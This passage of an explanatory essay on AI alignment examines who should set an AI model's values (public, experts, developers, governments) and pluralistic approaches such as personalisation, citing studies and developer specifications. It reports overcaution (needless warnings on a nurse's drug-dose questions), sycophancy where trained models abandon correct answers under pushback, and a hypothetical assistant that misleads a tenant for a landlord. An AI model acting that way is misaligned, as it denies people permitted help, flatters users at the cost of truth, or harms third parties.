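Some people have far more influence than others over which reasons are considered. According to Gabriel, private companies produced the largest share of the documents in Jobin's survey, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The documents' convergence on five principles may partly reflect who was able to write them.

Developers also know more about what is technically possible. Gabriel criticises the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values people choose. He suggests that reinforcement learning, because it maximises a reward, may be better suited to moral theories that maximise something than to theories based on rights. If so, the choice of training method favours some principles over others. In the leaflet dispute, a developer might say that it can't train the model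 to tell a genuine residents' group from a fake one. The other participants may be unable to check this claim, even though it could settle the dispute before they have discussed any values.

An agreement can also reflect unequal power, because people's willingness to accept it depends on what they would get without it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximating the agreement that people would reach, given limited time and resources. It presents fair deliberation as a way to stop one party from imposing its views. But it also assumes that the aim is mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, and mentions maximising the Nash product as one way to choose an agreement. The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement.

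In the 70/30 example, response X gives the majority 10 and the minority 1, Z gives them 8 and 4, and Y gives both 6. If both groups would get nothing without an agreement, the Nash product selects Z. But suppose the majority could get 6 from a rival company's model, while the minority would still get nothing.

| | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
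| Z | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 0 |

X now has the highest Nash product. The minority's score falls from 4 to 1 only because the majority has a better alternative, which is a poor reason to offer the minority.

Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest changing the approach to centre on impartial deliberation. Behind a veil of ignorance, people couldn't use their group's power to bargain because they wouldn't know which group they belonged to. Real participants do know, so organisers would have to reduce the effects of unequal power in other ways, such as paying people to attend, giving them independent technical advisers and letting them add questions to the agenda. These measures would help the residents challenge a developer's claims, but the developer would still control the model unless somebody could enforce the decision.

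### What people could accept and what they do accept

People may reject a principle that they could reasonably accept. A landlord might reject a rule that he would have thought fair if he hadn't known he was a landlord. The reverse also happens, as when a tenant who doesn't know her rights accepts a rule that ignores them. Approval is therefore evidence that a principle is justifiable, but not proof.

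The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a test based on actual approval. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the model should give an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while 60 per cent of each side approve of another. The test favours the second answer, although the first has higher average approval if the sides are equal in size. Taken literally, the test would also favour an answer with 40 per cent approval on both sides over one with 80 and 70 per cent, even though fewer people on each side would approve of it. The test is also hard to apply to the residents' leaflet, which is meant to leave out the other side's case.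 People could instead judge the policy by saying whether they would accept a model that wrote leaflets for both sides on the same terms.

Researchers can apply similar standards to a written specification. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes criteria for judging both an AI constitution and the behaviour of the model trained on it. Two of the criteria, fairness and consensus, draw on Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. Researchers can use a survey to find out how many people accept the document, but they need an argument to decide whether the others could reasonably accept it.

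A developer may have good reasons for a decision and still lack the right to make it. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that when reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, RLHF and training with a constitution provide neither enough reason to believe that a controversial response is right nor political legitimacy for giving it.

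Gabriel thinks that democratic processes can add legitimacy because they show that people have actively endorsed the principles, not just that the principles are justified. He suggests that less powerful AI may not need this endorsement, but that systems making decisions on a national or international scale may. A majority vote isn't everyone's endorsement, so the people who lose also need a reason to accept the result. If a company's staff work out in private what everyone could reasonably accept, nobody outside the company has authorised them to make the decision, even if the principles they find are good.

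## Public, experts or developers: who should decide

Suppose many people buy their food through an AI assistant, and its developer has to decide whether the assistant will order meat. Customers can argue that they should set the rule because it restricts them. Moral philosophers can argue that they have thought harder about animals than most customers. The developer built the assistant and is responsible for what it does, while the government already makes the laws on food and farming.

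Steingrüber and Baum call an approach democratic if the people affected set a model's rules, and epistocratic if the rules come from experts or philosophical theories. They point out that the rules can be legal or social as well as moral. Taking discarded food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, while talking too loudly in public may break a social rule without being immoral. People disagree about each kind of rule, and about which kind should take priority when they conflict, so moral philosophers don't have all the relevant expertise.

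### The public's case

People usually know more about their own lives than experts do. A nurse can tell a developer that a warning on every question about drug doses wastes her time. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that those groups probably wouldn't disadvantage themselves. But they say supporters of democracy must show that the public would do better and explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. People's knowledge of their own interests is a better reason to listen to them than to let a majority decide, because people who have never worked on a ward could easily outvote the nurses.

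A different argument is that large groups make more accurate decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

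Real voters rarely judge independently, because they read the same news and talk to one another. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions, but Steingrüber and Baum say democrats would have to show those assumptions hold for AI alignment. A panel of experts could also use the theorem to defend its own majority votes. The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, which is awkward for people whose reason for supporting democracy is that we can't be sure moral questions have one.

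If experts would choose better rules, neither argument gives the public a right to decide. Many people think the public still has that right, because those who must live under a rule are entitled to a say in it.

### The argument from coercion

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising defence of this entitlement appeals to coercion, which they distinguish from authority. A teacher has authority over pupils if her instructions give them a real reason to act, whereas a police officer has coercive power because he can restrict what people are free to do. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed makes its passenger go slower without commanding her to. If this is coercion, the people who chose the car's rules are responsible for it, and the car is only their means. Someone who controls your bank account can coerce you in a similarly indirect way.

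The argument has four premises:

- The people who set an AI system's rules can coerce its users through those rules.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure can justify it.
- Leaving the rules to experts can't prevent unjustified coercion.

If all four claims are true, we have a reason to prefer democratic rules even when experts would write better ones, but Steingrüber and Baum find a difficulty with each claim.

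Whether the first premise is true depends on what else the user can do. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop. It restricts her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if shops accepted orders only through that assistant, she would lose a real freedom. A wider choice of models wouldn't help a tenant who receives an eviction letter, because her landlord chooses the model. She also isn't a user, so her claim to a say has to rest on the letter's effect on her rather than on coercion in this sense.

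The second premise assumes that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and that nobody is certain enough about the right rules to supply that justification. These assumptions are in tension, since someone unsure about morality should also be unsure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that democrats could answer by being more certain about some moral claims than others. This seems reasonable, as people can doubt whether eating meat is wrong without doubting that restrictions need a justification. But it also means that the argument has little force against uncontroversial rules. For example, hardly anyone thinks a developer needs a vote before making an assistant refuse to help poison a neighbour, even though the refusal restricts the user.

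A democratic procedure may not be able to do what the third premise requires. The procedure itself is difficult to justify, and there may be very little that everyone can agree on. Customers might all agree that the assistant shouldn't order stolen food, but they won't all agree on whether it should order meat. If the developer adds rules beyond what everyone agrees on, some customers will again face restrictions they never accepted. A majority vote has the same effect on the losers, so its supporters have to explain why having had a vote makes the restrictions acceptable.

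Experts could answer the fourth premise by ensuring that people always have a choice of differently aligned systems, which would remove the coercion, or by justifying their rules with a method designed for moral uncertainty. If either works, preventing coercion is no longer a reason to prefer the public to the experts.

The argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that people can't realistically avoid, such as one a benefits office requires claimants to use, and for rules that restrict those people on contested grounds. It is much weaker for a chatbot that has several competitors.

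### Whether training methods can justify the rules

Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing (collecting moral judgements from many people), RLHF and training with a constitution cannot justify a controversial answer, though developers sometimes present their training methods as giving people a say. For example, if 60 per cent of a company's annotators prefer that a model refuse to discuss abortion, their preference is weak evidence about whether it should refuse. Nobody else authorised the annotators to decide, either.

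Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses the problem of determining what the rules should be with the problem of making the model follow them. The three methods address the second problem, and each is compatible with either democracy or rule by experts. A representative assembly or a panel of philosophers could write a model's constitution or supply the comparisons for RLHF.

This reply shows that a training method is not undemocratic in itself. But it doesn't help a developer that never used a separate procedure to choose the rules. For InstructGPT, the researchers' instructions and the annotators' rankings settled both problems at once. Schuster and Kilov's criticism still applies to a developer that thinks using human feedback gives it the authority to choose the rules.

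### The case for experts

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that popular support wouldn't make a discriminatory policy just. He shares Gabriel's doubts about preferences and concludes that preferences are evidence about how to align a model but not the final standard.

A model that followed local opinion would have to accommodate views like those that *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites from large surveys. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In many countries, most people reject homosexuality.

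They therefore want developers to commit to a minimum standard that public opinion can't override. A model should be competent, which means solving people's actual problems, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond this minimum, it could adapt to people's values on questions such as how to balance economic growth against conservation, or independence against duty to family.

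Some of their evidence is weaker than it appears. They report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People can believe this and still hate it, so the figure doesn't show that they approve of corruption.

A bigger problem is that the floor doesn't clearly exclude the views that Kazeev and Phan object to. They defend the floor on the grounds that each part has a benchmark independent of people's preferences. Researchers can compare a model's factual claims with reality, for instance, and its advice with the results. But Kazeev and Phan accept that values, such as views on gender roles, have no such benchmark. A model can report the evidence that hitting children harms them, even though parents can lawfully do so in more than 130 jurisdictions. But no measure of accuracy or honesty shows that a model should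 treat same-sex couples as equals. A developer needs a moral principle for that, such as equal respect, and people disagree about moral principles.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a different case against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that calls for wider participation don't answer a real need for legitimacy, that they duplicate the work of existing institutions, and that participation takes resources in a way that can itself cause injustice. For example, people with free evenings could have more influence than a single parent who works nights. These objections concern extra participation, not democratic government, so they support leaving decisions to elected legislatures and regulators at least as much as they support leaving them to moral experts.

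Experts also have interests and blind spots. Neuman warns that a model's consistent appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the professional norms of educational and technological institutions. Those norms may be defensible, but he says calling them unbiased would make the morality of one time and place the standard for judging all others. A panel of experts from those institutions could make the same mistake.

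### How experts could handle moral uncertainty

Experts don't have to agree on a moral theory before they recommend a rule. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that they could "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a method that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a given theory supports choosing it. The experts estimate how likely each theory is to be correct, and then calculate

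expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories of (probability that the theory is correct × the option's choiceworthiness according to it)

Suppose they are deciding whether the shopping assistant should order meat, and they give an 80 per cent probability to the theory that animal suffering matters little and 20 per cent to the theory that it matters a great deal.

| | Suffering matters little (80%) | Suffering matters a great deal (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
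|---|---|---|---|
| Order the meat | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Suggest an alternative, then order what the customer chooses | 8 | −25 | 1.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simply ordering the meat scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2. This is the lowest score, even though the experts think the theory that favours ordering it is probably correct, because the other theory counts it as such a serious wrong. Suggesting an alternative has the highest score, although neither theory ranks it first.

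The result depends on putting the two theories on a common scale, which is as difficult as comparing two people's satisfaction. If the experts doubled all the numbers in the second column, suggesting an alternative would score −3.6 and refusing would score highest. An unlikely theory can also determine the decision if its scores are extreme. If ordering meat scored −1,000 under a theory with a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected choiceworthiness of ordering meat would be about −0.1, which is still worse than refusing.

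The method is still useful despite these problems, because it requires experts to state their assumptions, so other people can see which ones determine the result. But a customer may think the second theory has no chance of being right, and the calculation doesn't explain why the experts' probabilities should override hers. Steingrüber and Baum note that democrats could reject the calculation as the wrong kind of justification. That seems right when the dispute is about who may decide. A surgeon may be much better than her patient at estimating his chance of survival, but she still needs his consent to operate.

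### What developers claim

Developers have some good arguments for deciding themselves. They know what training can achieve and can correct mistakes quickly. Somebody also has to write many detailed instructions, and no public assembly would have time to do that. And companies usually design their products without a public vote, just as a supermarket can decide to sell only vegan food.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell as its primary author and says that Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Other people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to give it more trust than business customers or users because it trains Claude and is "ultimately responsible" for it. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

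Anthropic also writes that staff who bypassed those processes would have no legitimate authority over Claude. This guards against an employee or faction taking control of the model. But legitimacy in this sense means only that a decision came through the company's proper channels, not that the company has the right to settle a matter for outsiders who disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and says it aims for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Its own staff decide whether a judgement meets that standard, unless they ask the stakeholders.

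OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a less centralised drafting process. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and dozens of people have contributed text. A broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. That is encouraging, but colleagues who chose to work for the same company probably disagree less than its users do.

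OpenAI also limits its own role, arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So it makes most rules defaults that users or business customers can change, and reserves fixed rules mainly for serious harms, illegality and attempts to undermine the chain of command. OpenAI still decides which harms are serious enough for a fixed rule, and letting the user choose does not help a third party such as the tenant.

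OpenAI and Anthropic both invite outsiders to comment. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec. In 2025, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but acknowledged that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should relate to teenagers. Anthropic's announcement of its constitution, *Claude’s new constitution*, gives useful feedback from the public as one reason for publishing the document.

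Critics have taken up Anthropic's invitation. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Belshaw objects on the blog *Open Thinkering* that Anthropic chose which experts to consult and which values mattered most, while the communities affected had no power to decide. The same distinction between consulting people and letting them decide applies to OpenAI's feedback, because a company can change its rules in response to outsiders and still keep the right to ignore them.

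Developers have a stake in the result. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among its three goals. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid causing the company reputational, legal, political or financial harm, though it also tells Claude not to favour its interests in other ways. These are normal concerns for a business, but they make the developer a party to some of the disputes it settles. For example, if a truthful answer about an election would anger an important customer, the public has a reason to want someone else to make the rule for such answers.

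### Governments

An elected government can claim to represent people who never use a model as well as those who do, and it can make a company comply. Anthropic accepts that regulation can legitimately influence its decisions. But a government has its own political interests and may use its power to favour its supporters' views.

The United States government has tried to influence models through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle barred developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example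 of ideological dogma.

A purchasing condition is easier to justify than a rule for every model, since any large customer can specify what it wants to buy. But a developer may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government. Requiring neutrality also doesn't settle what is neutral. Supporters of the order could say that developers had already taken a side and the government was correcting this, while opponents could say that the government took a side when it called one position in a political dispute a dogma.

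Kazeev and Phan suggest one limit on what governments may demand. They distinguish laws that require a model to omit something, such as the European "right to be forgotten", from laws that require it to state something false. They think a developer should follow the first kind as narrowly as possible and disclose that it is doing so. If a law of the second kind permits silence, they think the developer should have the model decline to discuss the subject. If the law doesn't permit silence, they say the developer must either obey or leave the market. This limit works well for factual claims, but it gives less guidance when a government requires a model to take a position on a question of value, because evidence can't show that the position is false.

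A government's authority also has geographical limits. Voters can remove their own government but have no say over another government's rules, even if those rules change the model they use.

### Dividing the decision

These objections count against giving any one group complete control. Steingrüber and Baum break the choice of a rule into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, judging their strength and combining them. They suggest that the public and experts could divide this work by step or by type of case. For example, the public could identify the reasons, and experts could add any that were missing or veto some of them.

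An open-ended expert veto would give the experts too much power, because they could reject any result they disliked by calling it unjust. A veto is easier to defend if its grounds are fixed in advance, for instance as a list of basic rights, and the experts must publish their reasons. Kazeev and Phan similarly propose publishing each version of their floor with a rationale that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge. Such challenges are worth making only if someone other than the experts who wrote the floor can rule on them.

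If the developer keeps the final say, public consultation can reveal needs that staff have overlooked, but it doesn't resolve the objection that people are subject to rules they had no part in making. For contested rules that people can't avoid, a representative body would need the power to decide, not just advise. Basic rights would still limit its decisions, so a majority couldn't vote to have the model demean a minority.

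In the dispute over campaign leaflets, experts could estimate how far labels or refusals reduce fake campaigns. A body that included residents and voters, whether or not they used the model, could then decide how much cheap political writing was worth giving up for that protection. The developer would explain what its model could reliably do and write the detailed instructions, and independent engineers would check its claims. This arrangement gives the people affected a real say without asking them to estimate technical risks, and it uses the developer's knowledge without letting the developer judge matters in which it has an interest.

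Such a process would be slow and expensive, which is part of Himmelreich's complaint. It makes little sense for a rule about how many bullet points to use, or for most defaults that a user can change without affecting anyone else. It is most justified when a rule places serious burdens on third parties or when people have no practical alternative to the system.

Deciding which questions belong in which category is a source of power. A developer might call the meat rule a private matter and leave it to each customer, but someone who thinks animals have moral claims would say it affects third parties. If the developer alone sorts the questions, it can keep any decision from the representative body by calling it technical or private. The body therefore needs the right to take up questions that the developer has classified in either way.

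## Many models or settings instead of one

If a developer treats a question as private, it can let each customer decide. People who eat meat could set their shopping assistant to order it and vegans could set theirs to refuse, so neither group would have to outvote the other. The impossibility claim concerns one system aligned to everyone at once, so it might not apply to several systems, or to one with several settings.

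In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers themselves proposed models that can take on the preferences of a particular group, or that people can easily fine-tune (train further) or prompt to do so. Groups with different values could then use different models. The researchers warned that these models might still affect the rest of society, that somebody would have to decide whose preferences to include, and that groups would need a way to opt out of harmful processes. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Personalisation within bounds*. They quoted the claim that no model can satisfy everyone's preferences and replied that personalisation avoids the problem, because it aims to fit many sets of preferences at once instead of finding one for everybody.

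### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect several sets of values. They would lead to quite different responses to a question such as "Should cannabis be legalised?"

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers together. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked about cannabis, the model might set out the arguments for full legalisation, for medical use only and for a complete ban. An earlier system merged the answers of several models, each trained on a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large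 Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover the range directly.

People with opposed views could all accept a response that presents the range of reasonable answers, so this approach doesn't need separate models. But somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a range that is too wide gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models struggle to do this. A range of answers is also little help when the model has to act. It can explain both sides of the debate about giving teenagers advice on ecstasy, but it must still either give the advice or withhold it.

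A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer selects. From a libertarian perspective, it might say that adults should decide for themselves what to take. From a public health perspective, it might support legal sales with a ban on advertising. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism in which the perspective is one user's values.

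It can be hard to tell whether a model has really adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports tests of models meant to follow an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, models produced similarly accurate outputs despite differing greatly in how closely they followed it. A model could therefore pass a test on familiar cases but depart from the organisation's values on a new case.

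A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 60 per cent of a country favoured legalisation, 30 per cent medical use only and 10 per cent a ban, the model would argue for legalisation in about 600 of every 1,000 conversations. This is useful for predicting survey results, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. As a way of treating users fairly, it amounts to random dictatorship with a new draw for each conversation, so the view a user hears depends on chance, and the model still expresses harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

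Ordinary alignment training seems to reduce this third kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Google's Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after it. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and for GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. By comparison, the distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26. The distance rose for every model they tested on these questions, though the models are old and the researchers called their evidence initial.

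### Personalisation within limits

Kirk and colleagues think there should be limits on what users can change. A user might reasonably want a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but a racist one could harm other people. They propose three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier cannot override a higher one.

- **Tier one** covers responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block them.
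- **Tier two** covers the restrictions and requirements that the model's provider, or a business building a product on it, chooses to add.
- **Tier three** covers whatever the user wants within those limits.

A tier-two rule might require a model to present several viewpoints on contentious topics. A user who asked for a committed libertarian answer about cannabis would then also get the opposing arguments.

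*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. People often distinguished between what the model should do by default and what it should do if someone asked. Annotators can't express that distinction if they only choose between two responses, but a system with defaults and settings can act on it.

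### Training models for particular groups

A choice of perspectives is of little use if the models don't represent them well. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with data from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans on politics and society. They divided respondents into 13 groups by party, gender, education, income and marital status. They then adapted four small open models to each group in three ways: describing the group in a one-line instruction, training the model to imitate replies that argued for the group's most common answers, and training it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

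The researchers tested the models on 265 questions kept out of training. The table shows the results for questions where the groups' most common answers differed.

| Method | Group's own model chose the group's answer | Another group's model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line description | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Imitation training | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

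DPO clearly moved the models' answers closer to those of their own groups, but the models still gave a different answer from their group about six times in ten. The one-line description made hardly any difference. Larger models may follow such descriptions better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a setting labelled with a group's name represents that group.

DPO improved the match for every group, but it also widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in all five divisions. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and training roughly doubled the difference. They also started closer to men than to women, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher. The widening was statistically clear for party, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. Every group within a division had the same number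 of training examples, so a developer that uses the same amount of data for each group may still serve some groups better than others.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected new ratings instead of using surveys. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge responses to prompts about gender, then trained versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On the researchers' measures, training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 5.0 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings produced scores 4.7 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings. For toxicity, training on women's ratings produced scores 3.4 points better than training on men's.

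These differences show that the choice of raters affects the model, but they don't show that one group's model is better. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. The groups seem to disagree about what emotional awareness looks like, so scoring all the models on one scale favors one group's view over another's.

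### Leaving for another model

One argument holds that developers need a democratic vote to set contested rules because those rules coerce users. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this argument would fail if people could always switch to a differently aligned model, because no developer could then coerce its users.

This argument from exit holds only if the available models differ on the disputed point. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that the sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 140,000 models, many of them adapted to particular uses. But a large number of products can give a misleading impression of choice, because any limits that the provider of a popular model imposes carry over to every application built on it. A user who dislikes one company's default may also find much the same default at other companies. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others,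 which found that preferences varied much less among 21 leading models than among 15,000 people in five countries.

Switching must also be easy. You lose little by leaving a chatbot that has no information about you, but a personalised one may have learned from months of your feedback. A new model has none of that information, which Kirk and colleagues call the cold start problem. Personalisation can thus make a model better for you and harder to leave, unless you can take your settings and history with you. The alternatives must also be affordable.

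Finally, she must not be required to use a particular system. A pupil whose school sets all its homework through one AI tutor can't escape the tutor's rules by using a different model at home. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that AI systems could become hard to leave, as social media platforms did because so many other people used them.

Steingrüber and Baum's argument is conceptual, and they give no figures for how many people can switch models. They recommend safeguards against monopolies and against systems that are too uniformly aligned. The second matters because if ten competing companies all used the same contested rule, users would be no better off than under a monopoly. For now, the argument that users can switch is most convincing for adults who choose their own chatbot and care about something on which chatbots differ, such as tone.

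### People who don't use the model

The argument from exit concerns users, but a model's behaviour also affects other people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) judges a system's alignment by the interests of everyone it affects. He argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and openly and still be misaligned if it serves one group at the expense of others. For example, a landlord's personalised assistant might follow his wishes exactly and mislead his tenant.

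A greater variety of models can leave the tenant worse off. Suppose ten companies offer models, and nine of them refuse to misstate the notice period in an eviction letter. A landlord who wants to deceive his tenant will use the tenth. A single shared model that followed the majority's rule would have protected her. Competition can even push developers to allow this kind of deception, because landlords, not tenants, choose the model.

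Protecting people like her requires a limit that applies to every provider, which is why Kirk and colleagues base their first tier on law. Such a limit is still difficult to enforce because, as they point out, anyone with enough skill and computing power can run a version of an openly released model without it.

Personalisation may also affect people who never meet its users. If each voter's model repeats that voter's politics, everyone is affected by a more divided electorate. Kirk and colleagues list polarisation among the main risks, but their evidence comes mostly from social media, and they describe much of their analysis as informed speculation. Their work gives reason to watch for polarisation, but only weak grounds for assuming that it will be large.

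### Who defines the groups

Someone also has to decide which groups or perspectives to offer. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes variety in a system's outputs from a share in the power to decide its categories, evidence and methods of aggregation. A developer can offer a wide variety of outputs without sharing any of that power.

One of Mushkani's cases is a two-year project to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants, including 30 community organisations, suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons of images and used majority voting to turn them into training data. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral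 answer may mean that the images involve a balanced trade-off or that people disagree, and training on a single preferred image loses this information. The participants helped choose the criteria, which is more than most users get to do, but that didn't by itself give them the right to revise the method later.

Any list of groups will also leave some people out. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the only political groups were Democrats and Republicans, so there was no political model for independents. They divided people in five ways, which gives 108 possible combinations, but they trained separately for each of the 13 groups rather than for each combination. A Republican woman who has never married belongs to at least three groups, whose models may give her three different answers.

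Even people who clearly belong to a group may disagree with it. Zhao and colleagues trained each group's model on the group's most common answer, which less than half the group may hold when there are several options. Ali and colleagues measured how much people in the same group agreed about toxicity, and the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead a model to stereotype the people it is supposed to represent.

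Personalising for individuals avoids some of this, but a developer who knows little about a new user may guess her preferences from those of people who seem similar. Kirk and colleagues call this profiling and object that she never agreed to it. It may be better to let users set the trade-offs themselves. Sorensen and colleagues describe models that a user could steer by weighting different aims, such as helpfulness and caution. Users would not have to say which group they belonged to, but the developer would still choose the aims.

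### Flattery and isolation

A model that fits its user's views may also tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalised models will confirm people's existing biases and, by seeming sympathetic, encourage unhealthy attachments.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether group training itself changes sycophancy. In one test, they challenged a model's answers to factual questions by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer. In another, they used posts from an online forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and measured how strongly the model sided with the poster. The test questions contained no information about the user's group, so a trained model couldn't be adapting to the user.

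Training changed the models' sycophancy in ways that varied by group. Some measures rose while others fell, so averaging them hid much of the change. A model could hedge less but give in more readily on substance. Models trained with DPO matched their groups' opinions better than models trained by imitation and shifted less in the harmful directions, so better representation doesn't have to mean more sycophancy. But a developer that checks only whether each model shares its group's opinions won't notice that one group's model has become more likely to abandon a correct answer.

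### When the argument moves to the limits

Suppose a developer lets 100 users choose how its model discusses cannabis. Forty want a balanced answer, 35 want the case for legalisation and 25 want the case against. If the model must answer everyone the same way, at least 60 users miss their first choice. Offering three settings can give all 100 their first choice, provided they care only about their own conversations.

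Now suppose ten of the campaigners for legalisation want a setting that leaves out the health risks. Thirty other users think nobody should have that setting, because a friend or a child might rely on the answers. The remaining sixty don't mind. The developer must disappoint either the ten or the thirty, and adding more settings won't help, because the thirty object to the setting's existence. Making it available only on request might satisfy some of the thirty, but people would then be compromising over which settings to allow, just as they had to compromise over the single model.

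The figures are invented, but people do disagree about limits. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people asked for guardrails and others rejected them. Kirk and colleagues leave open how companies should decide what belongs in their second tier, beyond content that is already illegal.

Someone must also choose the default for users who never open the settings. The developer could ask each user at sign-up, which would work for a few important questions but not for thousands. Kirk and colleagues add that people may come to behave more like a technology's defaults, so the choice of default could shape what users later say they want.

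In the example, variety reduces the number of disappointed users from at least 60 to 10 or 30. It could reduce the number of disputes even more, since people rarely have grounds to object to the length, tone or political slant of someone else's private conversation. The remaining disputes, about deceiving tenants, advising children or influencing elections, are harder. They still need a collective decision, because a limit that each user can switch off doesn't protect anyone else. But a representative body with a few dozen limits to consider could spend far more time on each than if it also had to choose every default.

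## How much people disagree, and about what

The more people disagree, the more limits and defaults need a collective decision. If most people want the same behaviour, a developer can set one default and take special care over a few contested areas. If they disagree about most things, the outcome depends far more on the aggregation rule and on who decides. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but they were a small, selected group who worked mostly on everyday writing tasks. Three newer datasets, PRISM, Community Alignment and CoVal, draw on more people and were designed to bring out differences between them.

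### PRISM

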